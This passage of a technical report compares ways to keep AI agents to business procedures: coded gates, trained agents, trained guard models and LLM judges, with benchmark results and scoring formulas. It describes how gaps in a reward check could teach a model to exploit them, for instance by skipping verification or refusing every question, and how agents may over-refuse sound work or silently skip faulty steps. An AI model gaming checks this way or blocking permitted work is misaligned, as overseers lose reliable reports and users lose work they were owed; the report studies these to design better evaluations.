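A firm that changes its refund policy can edit a prompt in minutes. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model trained on one policy could adapt to new rules without retraining. Qwen3-32B without this training succeeded in 53% of tasks when the policy was in its prompt. After training with the full method on 30,000 traces, it succeeded in 25% when new rules overrode part of the old policy and in 5% when a new policy replaced it entirely. After training by imitation alone, it succeeded in none.

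More training on traces helped with partial changes but not with full replacement, where the success rate stayed between 5% and 8% whatever the number of traces. The model's score on questions about the policy also fell, from 59 out of 100 with 1,000 traces to 13 with 30,000. The researchers suspect that imitation hard-codes task solutions instead of teaching the model to understand the rules.

A model trained on last year's refund limit may keep applying it even when the prompt contains the new one, which is a serious drawback for compliance. A firm would need to retrain the model after each rule change and test that it no longer applies the old rule.

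Retraining needn't take long. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the same travel, Zoom and insurance flowcharts that they had used to compare whole prompts with an orchestrator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote thousands of conversations that follow paths through each flowchart, and the small models learned to imitate them. The researchers estimate that a full cycle of writing conversations, training and a brief test takes 30 to 50 minutes on eight high-end processors, or three to four hours on one, and costs $50 to $80.

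Once trained, the small models were 128 to 462 times cheaper per conversation than Claude with the whole flowchart in its prompt. Most of the saving comes from replacing a large commercial model with a small one that the firm runs itself, and the estimate assumes the firm keeps its hardware busy.

The small models scored between 87% and 102% of what Claude scored on most measures of quality, but they failed more often in Zoom support and insurance. The trained model failed 11% of Zoom support conversations, compared with 0.5% for Claude with the whole flowchart in Dennis and colleagues' earlier study. In insurance, the trained model failed 9% and Claude failed 5%. Travel was the only domain where the trained model failed less often, at 5.5% compared with Claude's 11.5%.

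As in that earlier study, the agents had no tools to call, and a language model graded their conversations. These failure rates therefore can't show whether a trained model would carry out the checks in a real procedure.

Elkoussy and Perez trained a model to follow the procedure in its prompt. In principle, this avoids the problem of outdated rules, because the firm can change the prompt. It may also require a smaller change to the model. They adjusted only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, while Dennis and colleagues found that LoRA didn't work well for teaching a model the procedure itself.

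### Training the checker instead

A firm can also leave the agent unchanged and train a separate model to inspect its tool calls. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls this model a guard. The guard works as a gate, but it reads the policy as ordinary text instead of running coded rules.

The training process has ten rounds. In each round, one model writes requests designed to lead to permitted or forbidden calls, and an agent that hasn't seen the policy responds with a tool call. The software runs the call in a simulated environment, and a language model labels it as compliant or not. The researchers keep only calls that a program can also judge. The guard, Qwen3-14B, learns from equal numbers of compliant and noncompliant calls. The policies cover ten kinds of rule, such as limits on amounts, access to other people's records and actions that require two approvals.

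The table compares the trained guard with a Claude Sonnet 5 agent that has the policy in its prompt and regulates itself. A violation means at least one forbidden call ran in a test designed to provoke one.

| Set-up | Tests with a violation | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent regulates itself | 14.77% | 8.79% |
| Untrained Qwen3-14B as guard | 19.63% | 3.55% |
| Untrained Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.47% | 5.23% |
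| Trained Qwen3-14B as guard | 8.22% | 7.48% |

The trained guard does better than self-regulation on both measures. In scenarios from groups not used in training, violations fell from 13.16% to 7.89%. But the guard refused twice as many harmless requests as the same model did before training. An untrained Claude Haiku 4.5 let through slightly more violations than the trained guard and refused slightly fewer harmless requests, so a firm might reasonably prefer it and skip the training.

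The untrained Qwen model already flagged 97% of the forbidden calls, and training barely changed that figure. But the untrained model often marked these calls for verification, which didn't stop them in this test, and training mainly taught it to block them instead. Even when the researchers treated every flag as a block, the trained guard did better on both measures, so a stricter threshold would not have been enough.

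Shang and colleagues argue that training a guard is useful even when a program can label the training examples, because a firm often has its policy only as text. They add that a firm with a complete coded check can still use it, but they didn't test the guard against such checks. A guard that misses 8% of provoked violations would be a poor substitute for a program that compares a refund with a limit.

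The results don't show whether a trained guard can track a sequence of steps, which is a bigger gap for workflow rules. Every violation in their tests is visible from a single call and the current state of the database. The guard may also be too strict in unfamiliar settings. On VIOLA, a benchmark of recorded runs by groups of agents, it wrongly blocked something in 12 of 18 compliant runs, though each run gave it about 15 chances to make that mistake.

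### Do internalised rules generalise better?

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore et al., 2026) argues that an agent should reason about rules itself instead of having a gate impose them. It draws on organisational research, which finds that employees who have internalised a rule follow it in new situations, while those who only fear being caught stop following it when nobody is watching. A coded rule covers only the cases its author thought of, but an agent that understands the rule's purpose might recognise others.

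In the procurement project described earlier, a gate checked the order of steps but let the agent carry out steps the user had never asked for. An agent that understood the user's instruction would have waited.

Bandara and colleagues' evidence is limited, though. They gave agents in a simulated supermarket supply chain seven rules, with reasons where they seemed useful, and told them to check every action against the rules before taking it. The agents decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs, which covered four scenarios in one workflow. None of the runs used a gate for comparison, so they can't show that reasoning works better than enforcement.

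The rules were also in the prompt rather than in the weights, so the experiment tests prompting. The researchers acknowledge that the model reads the rules afresh each time and doesn't internalise them as a person would.

The scenarios also show little generalisation. In the example that Bandara and colleagues offer as proof of it, an agent refuses to contact a supplier that isn't in the registry of verified suppliers and picks a verified one. But one of the seven rules says to contact only suppliers in that registry, so a program that looks up the supplier would also have refused the call. In another scenario, the agent has to decide how to handle a $45,000 order when orders above $10,000 require human approval. It made the wrong decision in one of ten runs, a mistake that comparing the two numbers in code would have prevented. Bandara and colleagues recommend adding a deterministic gate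 where a firm needs certainty.

Studies that change a model's weights give mixed evidence. Elkoussy and Perez's model improved on new patterns, while Liu and colleagues' model mostly failed when the policy changed. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) had a stronger model solve scientific problems with the help of a procedure, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the solutions, then tested the trained model without the procedure. It solved 26% of the problems it had trained on, up from 11% before training. The benefit was much smaller on held-out problems, where it solved 10%, compared with 3% before training and 7% after training on solutions written without a procedure. Its accuracy on the individual steps of held-out problems fell slightly.

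### Learning the checker's gaps

If a process check misses some violations, an evaluation that uses it gives too high a score. The consequences are worse when a developer uses the check as a training reward, because the model gets full reward for those violations and may learn to commit them.

AgentLTL's ready-made test for "verify before paying" compares only the first call to each tool. An agent that verifies one customer and then pays refunds to two will pass. Verifying the second customer adds a step but no reward under this rule, so a model trained on it might well stop doing it. Other rules about call counts or arguments might catch this, but only if someone has written them.

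AgentLTL's evidence rule has a different gap, because an answer that names nothing specific passes automatically. Elkoussy and Perez checked the rule against an LLM judge that read the whole trace. 20.9% of answers passed the rule, but the judge found only 6.4% fully supported. They didn't use the rule in training. If they had used it alone, the easiest way for a model to earn the reward would have been to refuse every question.

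A trained guard can likewise pick up the tendencies of whatever labels its training examples. When Shang and colleagues used a program's labels instead of a language model's, the guard let through more violations (11.4% versus 8.2%) but refused fewer harmless requests. The examples were generated separately for each version, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

Elkoussy and Perez argue that using the same rules for training, enforcement and evaluation is an advantage because the three can't drift apart. This is convenient for enforcement but weakens evaluation, because a test built from the training rules has the same gaps and can't reveal that the model has learned to exploit them. Their accuracy results are somewhat better evidence than their compliance scores, since whether an answer is right doesn't depend on how the rules were written, but accuracy was also part of the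 reward.

A test of trained compliance therefore needs some rules that were not used in training, preferably written by someone else. For the refund agent, a tester could train it on the verification and confirmation rules, then test whether it also obeys a new rule that refunds above $200 need a manager's approval. The tester should also change a trained rule and check whether the agent follows the new version.

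A test of whether training worked has to run with the gate off, because the gate would block early payments either way and its refusals would guide the agent. With simulated tools, the tester can remove the gate without risking money. If the gate's log is the only evidence, the tester should at least count blocked attempts as failures.

### How the routes compare

| | Gate with coded rules | Trained agent | Trained checker |
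|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Blocks every call that breaks an encoded rule, if all calls pass through it | None, only a measured rate of compliance | None, only measured rates of misses and false alarms |
| Unforeseen cases | Covers only what the rule describes | May generalise, on limited evidence | Can read a new rule, but tests cover familiar kinds |
| Changing a rule | Edit and test the code | Edit the prompt, or retrain if the rule is in the weights | Edit the policy text and test again |
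| Running cost | Little computing, though refusals can lengthen runs | Can fall sharply if the prompt or the model shrinks | An extra model call for each check |
| Replacing the agent's model | The rules carry over | Training starts again | The checker carries over |

A correct gate on the payment tool would stop every improper payment, whereas testing a trained agent can only show that violations are probably rare. If the agent commits no violations in 300 independent test runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A firm that handles a million refunds a year could still make thousands of improper payments. The test also doesn't measure how the agent behaves with customers who act differently from the simulated ones.

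Training has an advantage over a gate when an agent skips a required step, because a gate can expose the omission but can't make the agent carry out the step. Missing calls were the most common failure in MANTRA's tests, and a model that habitually makes the right calls would avoid them. It would also trigger fewer refusals, so the gate would interrupt fewer runs that were going well.

A gate is therefore the better choice for a few actions that do serious or irreversible harm, especially when a program can easily check the conditions. Training makes more sense for long, stable procedures that an agent carries out many times, and for duties that depend on judgement. But training requires access to the model's weights or a provider's training service, which a firm may not have for the model it wants to use.

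### The missing comparison

The closest to a direct test is one of Dennis and colleagues' travel experiments, which compared two versions of Qwen 2.5 3B. One was trained on the flowchart, and the other was untrained but received one step at a time from an orchestrator. The trained version scored higher on task success (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.93), consistency, naturalness and handling of changes. But it failed 11 of 200 conversations, while the orchestrated version failed nine, so training improved the typical conversation but did not reduce failures.

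This comparison uses the same model and tasks, but the orchestrator only supplied instructions and never refused an action. The comparison also relied on a language model's opinion of the conversation, without a process check. The result is therefore better evidence about giving instructions step by step than about gates.

Elkoussy and Perez also came close to comparing enforcement with training directly. They had a gate, a training method and a single set of rules for both, but they tested the gate on seven larger models and trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model. Running the smaller model with and without training, and with and without the gate, would show how much each contributes alone and whether a trained model still gains anything from a gate.

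## What must the designer of a process evaluation choose, and what does each choice cost?

The way an evaluator sets up a test can greatly change an agent's score. In CXBENCH, the customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.4 passed both the outcome check and the process check in 20.83% of runs when the surrounding software submitted the forms, but in 0.83% when the agent submitted them itself. Most of that gap came from checks on how the agent submitted the form. The choice of grader, permitted routes and number of runs can affect scores as much.

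### A program or an LLM judge

CXBENCH's coded rules alone would have missed 329 of its 466 false passes, and its LLM judge alone would have missed 38. That is a good reason to use both, provided the judge is usually right.

Yu and colleagues had a software engineering expert grade 120 traces and compared the expert's grades with those of the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | Judge passed the process | Judge failed the process |
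|---|---|---|
| Expert passed it | 23 | 4 |
| Expert failed it | 10 | 83 |

The judge and the expert agreed on 106 of 120 traces, an accuracy of 88.33%. This makes the judge look better than it is, because a grader that failed every run would have agreed with the expert on 93 traces, or 77.5%. The expert agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 failing verdicts, but with only 23 of its 33 passing verdicts, a precision of 69.70%. If the judge makes similar mistakes elsewhere, CXBENCH probably counts too many runs as compliant, although the coded rules may catch some of the runs that the judge wrongly passes.

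The researchers used these same traces to refine the judge's instructions, so the judge may do worse on new ones. All 120 traces came from one agent, GPT-5.4-mini. With only one expert, there is no way to tell how often two would disagree.

Yu and colleagues also had a second model, GPT-6 Astra, judge 720 of the benchmark's traces. The share of runs that passed both checks barely changed, from 13.9% to 14.7%, and no model fell behind one it had been ahead of. But GLM-5.1's score rose from 21.7% to 28.3%, so the choice of judge can still affect a single model's score. The final process verdicts matched in 92% of runs, but that figure overstates the judges' agreement because a run that breaks a coded rule fails whatever the judge decides.

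Cohen's kappa is a better measure of agreement when most verdicts are the same. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each one passes a run:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the 120 traces above, chance agreement is 62.4%, so kappa is about 0.69.

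By the same calculation, agreement is much weaker on AgentLTL's evidence rule for final answers. Elkoussy and Perez found that the program and an LLM judge agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the program passed 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, so they would have agreed on about 75.4% by chance, and kappa is only 0.09. The figures also imply that only about 2.5% of answers passed both tests, so the program must have failed most of the answers that the judge accepted. That doesn't fit well with Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats the program's test as necessary but not sufficient.

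Judges seem to do best on narrow questions. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and three human experts scored 50 individual turns on four aspects of the agent's process. The judge's kappa with the experts was 0.851, close to the experts' 0.874 with each other. Gritta and colleagues used checklists of yes-or-no questions about research tasks, and GPT-4.1 gave the same answers as human annotators 95.6% of the time on one set of tasks and 98.1% on another. The choice of judge mattered here too, since o3-mini matched the annotators only 91.3% and 74.1% of the time. Gritta and colleagues also noticed that the judges' answers varied more when a question was ambiguous.

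Questions about a whole run are harder for an LLM judge to answer. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three LLM judges with human annotators on 200 examples from coding agents. The judges agreed well with people on specific checks, such as file reading and resource use, but struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, which meant tracking every action through a long log. Checking many workflow rules requires the same tracking. To make the judge's task easier, an evaluator can check order and counts with a program and ask the judge only about particular messages, such as whether the customer's reply amounts to a "yes".

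Someone still has to validate the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) describes a stronger design for this than CXBENCH's. Three experts independently labelled 100 runs, using the same information as the judge but without knowing its verdicts.

Planting faults is a cheaper way to test a judge because the right verdict is known without human labelling. *trajectory-judge* (2026) inserts known faults into traces, and any fault the judge reports in a clean trace is a false alarm. *BabelJudge* (2026) also damages good traces, for example by inserting an invented tool call or cutting the trace off halfway, and it pads some traces with redundant steps to test whether the judge prefers longer ones. For the refund agent, an evaluator could take 100 clean traces, move verification after payment in half of them, and count the judge's mistakes. Real violations are often subtler than planted ones, so a judge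 that passes this test could still miss real ones.

### One reference path or many permitted ones

A program that grades step order can compare the trace with a single reference path or check it against a graph of prerequisites. A reference path can be made by recording one good run, but the comparison can score a harmless change the same as a serious one.

UiPath's *Tool Call Order Evaluator*, part of a company's software for testing agents, offers two ways to make the comparison. An exact match scores 1 if the agent made the expected calls in the expected order with nothing added, and 0 otherwise. The alternative gives partial credit based on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of calls that appears in the same order in both traces, ignoring any calls in between:

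score = length of the longest common subsequence ÷ number of expected calls

Suppose the reference path for a refund is "verify, read the order, get confirmation, pay". In the prerequisite graph, verification must come first and payment last, but the agent can read the order before or after the customer confirms.

| Trace | Exact match | Longest common subsequence | Prerequisite graph |
|---|---|---|---|
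| Verify, read, confirm, pay | 1 | 1.00 | Pass |
| Verify, confirm, read, pay | 0 | 0.75 | Pass |
| Verify, read, pay, confirm | 0 | 0.75 | Fail |
| Pay, verify, read, confirm, pay | 0 | 1.00 | Fail |

Only the graph separates the good traces from the bad ones. The second trace is permitted, while in the third, payment comes before the customer agrees, yet the two traces tie on both comparisons with the reference. The last trace gets a perfect common-subsequence score because that score ignores the extra payment at the start.

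Kendall's τ, another common measure of order, has the same weakness. It is the number of pairs of steps in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The second and third traces each have one of six pairs reversed, so both score (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

Even when no steps have been reordered, a similarity score can be hard to interpret. Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WORKFLOWPERTURB* using 4,973 workflows, which are plans a model writes before anything runs, not traces of what an agent did. They removed, merged or reworded 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps, then used seven metrics to compare each of the 44,757 damaged versions with its original.

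The table shows the average scores for four of them. Chain F1 combines the share of the original's steps and the share of the new version's steps that match in order. BLEU measures overlap in wording. The judge is GPT-4o, with its scores rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Metric | 10%, 30%, 50% of steps removed | 10%, 30%, 50% of steps reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Chain F1 | 0.90, 0.76, 0.61 | 0.96, 0.91, 0.85 |
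| Kendall's τ | 0.81, 0.61, 0.44 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 |
| BLEU | 0.79, 0.52, 0.29 | 0.85, 0.66, 0.50 |
| LLM judge | 0.64, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 |

Chain F1 falls steadily as more steps disappear. The judge's score drops sharply at first and then hardly moves, so it's good at noticing that something is missing but poor at telling how much. BLEU falls steeply even when the researchers only reworded the steps, which should do no harm. (The mildest damage is worse than "10%" suggests. The median workflow has six steps and the researchers always changed at least one, so it usually means losing about a sixth of the plan.)

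Average scores are also unreliable for flagging flawed plans. Kanda and colleagues suggest flagging a plan for missing steps if its Chain F1 or a similar graph score falls below 0.75. That threshold missed 41.6% of the plans that had lost 30% of their steps. It also flagged 20.8% of the plans in which half the steps had been reworded without changing their meaning. A higher threshold would catch more missing steps but produce more false alarms.

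Comparing tool calls mostly avoids the rewording problem, because a tool's name is the same in every run. But Kanda and colleagues didn't test reordered steps, so their results don't show how these metrics respond when verification happens late. Chain F1 also weights every step equally, so a refund plan that omits verification scores the same as one that omits reading the order.

To build the graph, someone has to decide for each pair of steps whether the order matters. Four steps make six pairs and 20 steps make 190, although many of those decisions will be easy. A reference path may be enough to detect that a new version of an agent behaves differently from the old one. But to decide whether a run complied, an evaluator needs the graph or an equivalent set of rules, unless the procedure permits only one order.

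### One verdict or several scores

CXBENCH fails a run for any violation, even a minor one. A weighted score keeps minor faults from deciding the result, but the designer must judge how much each rule matters. In the Formula 1 example described earlier, GPT-4.1 missed only one of 12 questions. It scored 84 out of 100 with Gritta and colleagues' weights, but would have scored 92 if all the questions had counted equally.

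Averages can also hide a serious breach, since an agent that pays a stranger but does everything else properly might score 84 too. To prevent this, the designer can treat a few rules as essential, so that breaking any of them fails the run, and use the weighted score only for the rest.

Some evaluators go further and merge compliance with success. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* does this in a benchmark called MAC-Bench. (The benchmark in *MAC-Bench* (2026) is a different one, which scores outcomes and prescribes no workflow.) For each run, an auditor, which can be a program or an LLM judge, divides the severity weights of the broken rules by the total weight of the rules that apply. The compliance rate is 1 minus the average of these figures over all runs. The merged score is then:

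merged score = success rate × (1 − α × (1 − compliance rate))

The evaluator sets α according to how much violations matter. If α is 0, compliance doesn't affect the score, and if α is 1, the score is the success rate times the compliance rate. The choice of α can change which model ranks higher. In the published results, GPT-5 succeeded in 98.2% of runs with a compliance rate of 35.2%, and Claude 3 succeeded in 91.4% with a compliance rate of 52.1%. With α at 1, Claude 3 scores 47.6 and GPT-5 scores 34.6, but GPT-5 scores higher with any α below about 0.34.

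More seriously, the formula multiplies two averages, so it doesn't show whether the successful runs were the compliant ones. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its runs and complies fully in half. Its merged score is 25% whether these are the same runs, in which case half its work is usable, or different runs, in which case none of it is.

This happens with real data too. In CXBENCH, GPT-5.4 reached the right outcome in 64.17% of runs and passed the process check in 21.67%. Multiplying these gives 13.9%, but it actually passed both checks in 20.83% of runs. A simple table of counts avoids the problem:

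| GPT-5.4, 120 runs | Passed the process check | Failed the process check |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome | 25 | 52 |
| Wrong outcome | 1 | 42 |

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* also has a measure called the Machiavellian Gap, meant to detect agents that sacrifice compliance under pressure to keep succeeding. It is the absolute difference between the fall in the compliance rate and the fall in the success rate. An agent whose compliance falls by 60 points while its success rate stays the same gets a gap of 60, as does an agent that keeps to the rules but loses 60 points of success because it refuses improper requests. Keeping the sign of the difference would distinguish these two agents.

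Separate scores also help evaluators find faults in the test. Gritta and colleagues recommend inspecting runs where accuracy and compliance diverge, because the cause could be a shortcut, a mistake in the checklist or a valid route that nobody had anticipated. For GPT-5.4, an evaluator would start with the 52 runs in the top right of the table, which would be hard to find from a merged score.

### Log, warn, block or terminate

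An evaluator also has to decide how the test software responds when an agent tries to break a rule. Logging the attempt and letting the call run shows what the agent does unaided, but with real tools it also allows real harm, so this option suits simulated tools. Warning the agent or refusing the call shows how the agent recovers, but gives it information it would not otherwise have had.

Terminating the run limits the harm most but provides the least evidence. Termination lowered accuracy for all seven models in Elkoussy and Perez's tests. It can also distort the count of violations, because an agent stopped at the third step cannot break a rule that applies at the seventh. The evaluator should therefore measure compliance with each rule only in runs that reach the point where the rule applies.

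The scoring has to match whichever response the evaluator chooses. CXBENCH's comparison of two ways to submit a form shows what can go wrong. By default, the software submits the agent's draft once the customer has confirmed it. In the alternative, the agent has the submission tools and must get the customer's confirmation before using them. Yu and colleagues scored GPT-5.4 with the original checks, then again without some of them.

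| Who submits, and which checks apply | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| Software, all checks | 64.17% | 20.83% |
| Agent, all checks | 67.50% | 0.83% |
| Agent, without the coded rule against submitting directly | 67.50% | 7.50% |
| Agent, without any checks on submission | 67.50% | 18.33% |

The original checks included a rule that the agent must not submit the form itself. Failing an agent for using submission tools it was given is a poor measure of its conduct. When Yu and colleagues removed every check on the submission mechanism, the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 2.5 (20.83% against 18.33%), a difference that could easily be chance. They conclude that the original gap depended on the scoring.

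That doesn't show that it is safe to let the agent submit forms. The removed checks included whether the customer confirmed before submission and whether the submitted form matched the confirmed draft, and an agent with submission tools could fail either one. The third row keeps the coded versions of those two rules and has a pass rate of only 7.50%, but the LLM judge may still have penalised direct submission in that row, so the rate isn't a fair measure either. A better test would drop only the ban on direct submission, from both the judge's checklist and the program's rules, and keep everything that protects the customer.

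The paper is also unclear about whether both set-ups used the same runs. It states that they used the same recorded traces and that the researchers didn't rerun the agent. But the outcome rates differ, which shouldn't be possible if the runs were identical, so there were probably two sets of runs on the same tasks.

### How many runs

Ten runs of an agent give only a rough idea of its success rate. Yu and colleagues calculate the uncertainty with the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If *p* is the observed rate in *n* runs, the 95% interval is:

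(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For an agent that succeeds in ten out of ten runs, the interval is about 72% to 100%. For three out of ten, it is about 11% to 60%, and for two out of ten, about 6% to 51%.

In the Centian coding benchmark, Claude Opus succeeded on the first pass in all ten runs, and Claude Haiku in three. Their confidence intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. The two open models had three successes and two, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. Even ten successes in ten runs don't show that an agent is reliable enough to handle payments, because its true failure rate could be more than one in four.

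More runs narrow the interval, but each added run narrows it less. If the observed rate is 80%, the interval is 49% to 94% with ten runs, 71% to 87% with 100, and 77% to 82% with 1,000. Comparing two set-ups takes more runs than measuring one. An evaluator needs about 290 independent runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80%.

Repeated runs of one task are not independent, however. An agent that misunderstands a rule in one run will often misunderstand it in the next. If each task has *m* runs and the correlation between runs of the same task is *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent runs is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 50 tasks, five runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 250 runs are equivalent to about 83 independent ones. For estimating an average rate, adding tasks is usually better than adding repeats. Repeats are necessary for measuring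 consistency, as pass^k does. CXBENCH can't measure consistency because each model attempted each task once.

An evaluator who runs two set-ups on the same tasks can ignore the tasks where both gave the same result. In CXBENCH's comparison without submission checks, 12 tasks passed in both set-ups and 85 in neither. 13 tasks passed only when the software submitted the form, and 10 only when the agent did. The pass rates differ only because of these 23 tasks, and a split of 13 to 10 is no evidence that either set-up is better.

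The same uncertainty applies to tests of the grader. The judge's precision of 69.70% on process passes comes from 33 traces, so its interval is about 53% to 83%.

### When the procedure is wrong

A process check assumes that the procedure is right, but sometimes it isn't. In one case, stepwise execution exposed a warehouse tool that didn't check the barcode as it was supposed to. Other rules are defensible but not essential. For example, a CXBENCH insurance rule requires agents to read the policy summary before checking the reporter's authority, though the cited regulations don't require this. Agents broke that rule in 47 of the benchmark's 466 false passes, either by doing the steps in the wrong order or by leaving one out.

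An agent that notices a fault in a procedure should usually point it out and, if following the procedure would do harm, stop and ask a human. The benchmarks discussed so far offer little evidence on whether agents do this, and ordinary checks can penalise agents that do. Suppose someone has added a line to the refund procedure telling the agent to email the customer their full card number before paying the refund.

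| What the agent does | Outcome check | Process check | Sensible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails the number and pays | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Skips the email without telling anyone, and pays | Pass | Fail | Fail, but less serious |
| Stops, explains the problem and asks a human | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The two ordinary checks rank the best and worst responses in the wrong order, because only the worst response passes both and only the best fails both. If the agent skips the step without telling anyone, it protects this customer, but the firm never finds out that its procedure is faulty.

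To test whether an agent objects to faulty procedures, an evaluator can plant faults in some of them, such as a harmful instruction, two contradictory rules or a required tool that doesn't exist. The agent also needs an approved way to object, such as a tool that passes the case to a human with an explanation. A gate that restricts tools by stage must keep this one available throughout, because otherwise an agent with a good objection can only give up or try to get around the gate.

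The test should include sound procedures as well as faulty ones. Suppose it has 50 of each, and one agent stops on 45 faulty procedures and 20 sound ones, while another stops on 35 faulty and 2 sound. The first agent would score higher on a test with only faulty procedures, even though it would stop about 40% of the work in a firm where nearly all procedures are sound.

The drawback of this approach is that someone has to decide in advance which objections are justified. This is easy for an obviously harmful instruction but harder for the insurance rule. Following that rule does no harm, so an agent could reasonably comply and suggest a change afterwards.

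### A test with three arms

Suppose that a firm wants to know whether to rely on a prompt, a gate or training for its refund agent. It could run the same 200 simulated tasks in three arms, with the same procedure in the prompt each time:

- Prompt only: the software logs every call and lets it run.
- Gate: the software refuses calls that break a rule and gives the reason.
- Trained model, no gate: the firm trains the model on other tasks, perhaps with the gate in place, then removes the gate and logs every call.

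Every customer in this test is entitled to a refund, so the agent can recover from any correct refusal. The firm calculates three rates:

attempted-violation rate = runs in which the agent proposes a call that breaks a rule ÷ all runs

recovery rate = runs that the agent completes properly after a correct refusal ÷ all runs with a correct refusal

false-block rate = compliant calls that the gate refuses ÷ all compliant calls that the gate inspects

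A call breaks a rule here if it violates the procedure as people understand it, whether or not the gate refuses it, so someone has to review the refused calls and a sample of the permitted ones. The counts in the table are invented, and the process check considers only calls that ran.

| | Prompt only | Gate | Trained model, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempted violation | 60 of 200 (30%) | 64 of 200 (32%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
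| Runs in which a violation took effect | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Runs that recovered after a correct refusal | n/a | 48 of 64 (75%) | n/a |
| Compliant calls refused | n/a | 16 of 320 (5%) | n/a |
| Right outcome | 150 | 150 | 156 |
| Right outcome and process | 110 | 150 | 144 |

The prompt-only arm measures how well the model follows the procedure when nothing stops it from breaking the rules. In this arm, the model attempted a violation in 30% of runs (95% interval 24% to 37%), and 40 of its 150 right outcomes were false passes.

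The gate arm shows whether the agent can still finish its work after a refusal, and how often the gate interferes. The agent recovered in 75% of the runs with a correct refusal (63% to 84%). With the gate, the number of runs that were right in both outcome and process rose from 110 to 150. An evaluation of outcomes alone would miss this improvement, because 150 runs ended correctly with or without the gate.

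The gate had a false-block rate of 5%, but its 16 mistaken refusals made up 17% of all refusals, since it correctly refused another 80 calls. The firm can use the first figure to judge how much proper work the gate obstructs, and an evaluator can use the second to judge how far to trust a refusal as evidence against the agent.

The attempted-violation rates in the first two arms should be about the same, because the agent receives the same information in both until the gate first refuses a call. Here they are 30% and 32%. A large difference would suggest a fault in the test, such as prompts that differed between the arms or a gate that confused the agent by wrongly refusing an earlier call.

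The trained arm shows whether the model has learned the habit of following the procedure. Its attempted violations fell to 10% (7% to 15%), compared with 30% for the untrained model. The trained arm must be compared with the prompt-only arm because neither has a gate.

The trained model and the gate had similar numbers of runs with both the right outcome and the right process, at 144 and 150 respectively. But the trained model let a violation take effect in 20 other runs, while the gate allowed none. If those violations were missing receipts, the firm might accept them to avoid maintaining a gate. If they were payments to unverified customers, it would want the gate as well, and should add a fourth arm that tests the trained model behind it. If the trained model recovered from refusals as often as the untrained one did, 15 of the 20 violations would become proper refunds, for a total of about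 159 correct runs, minus any lost to false blocks.
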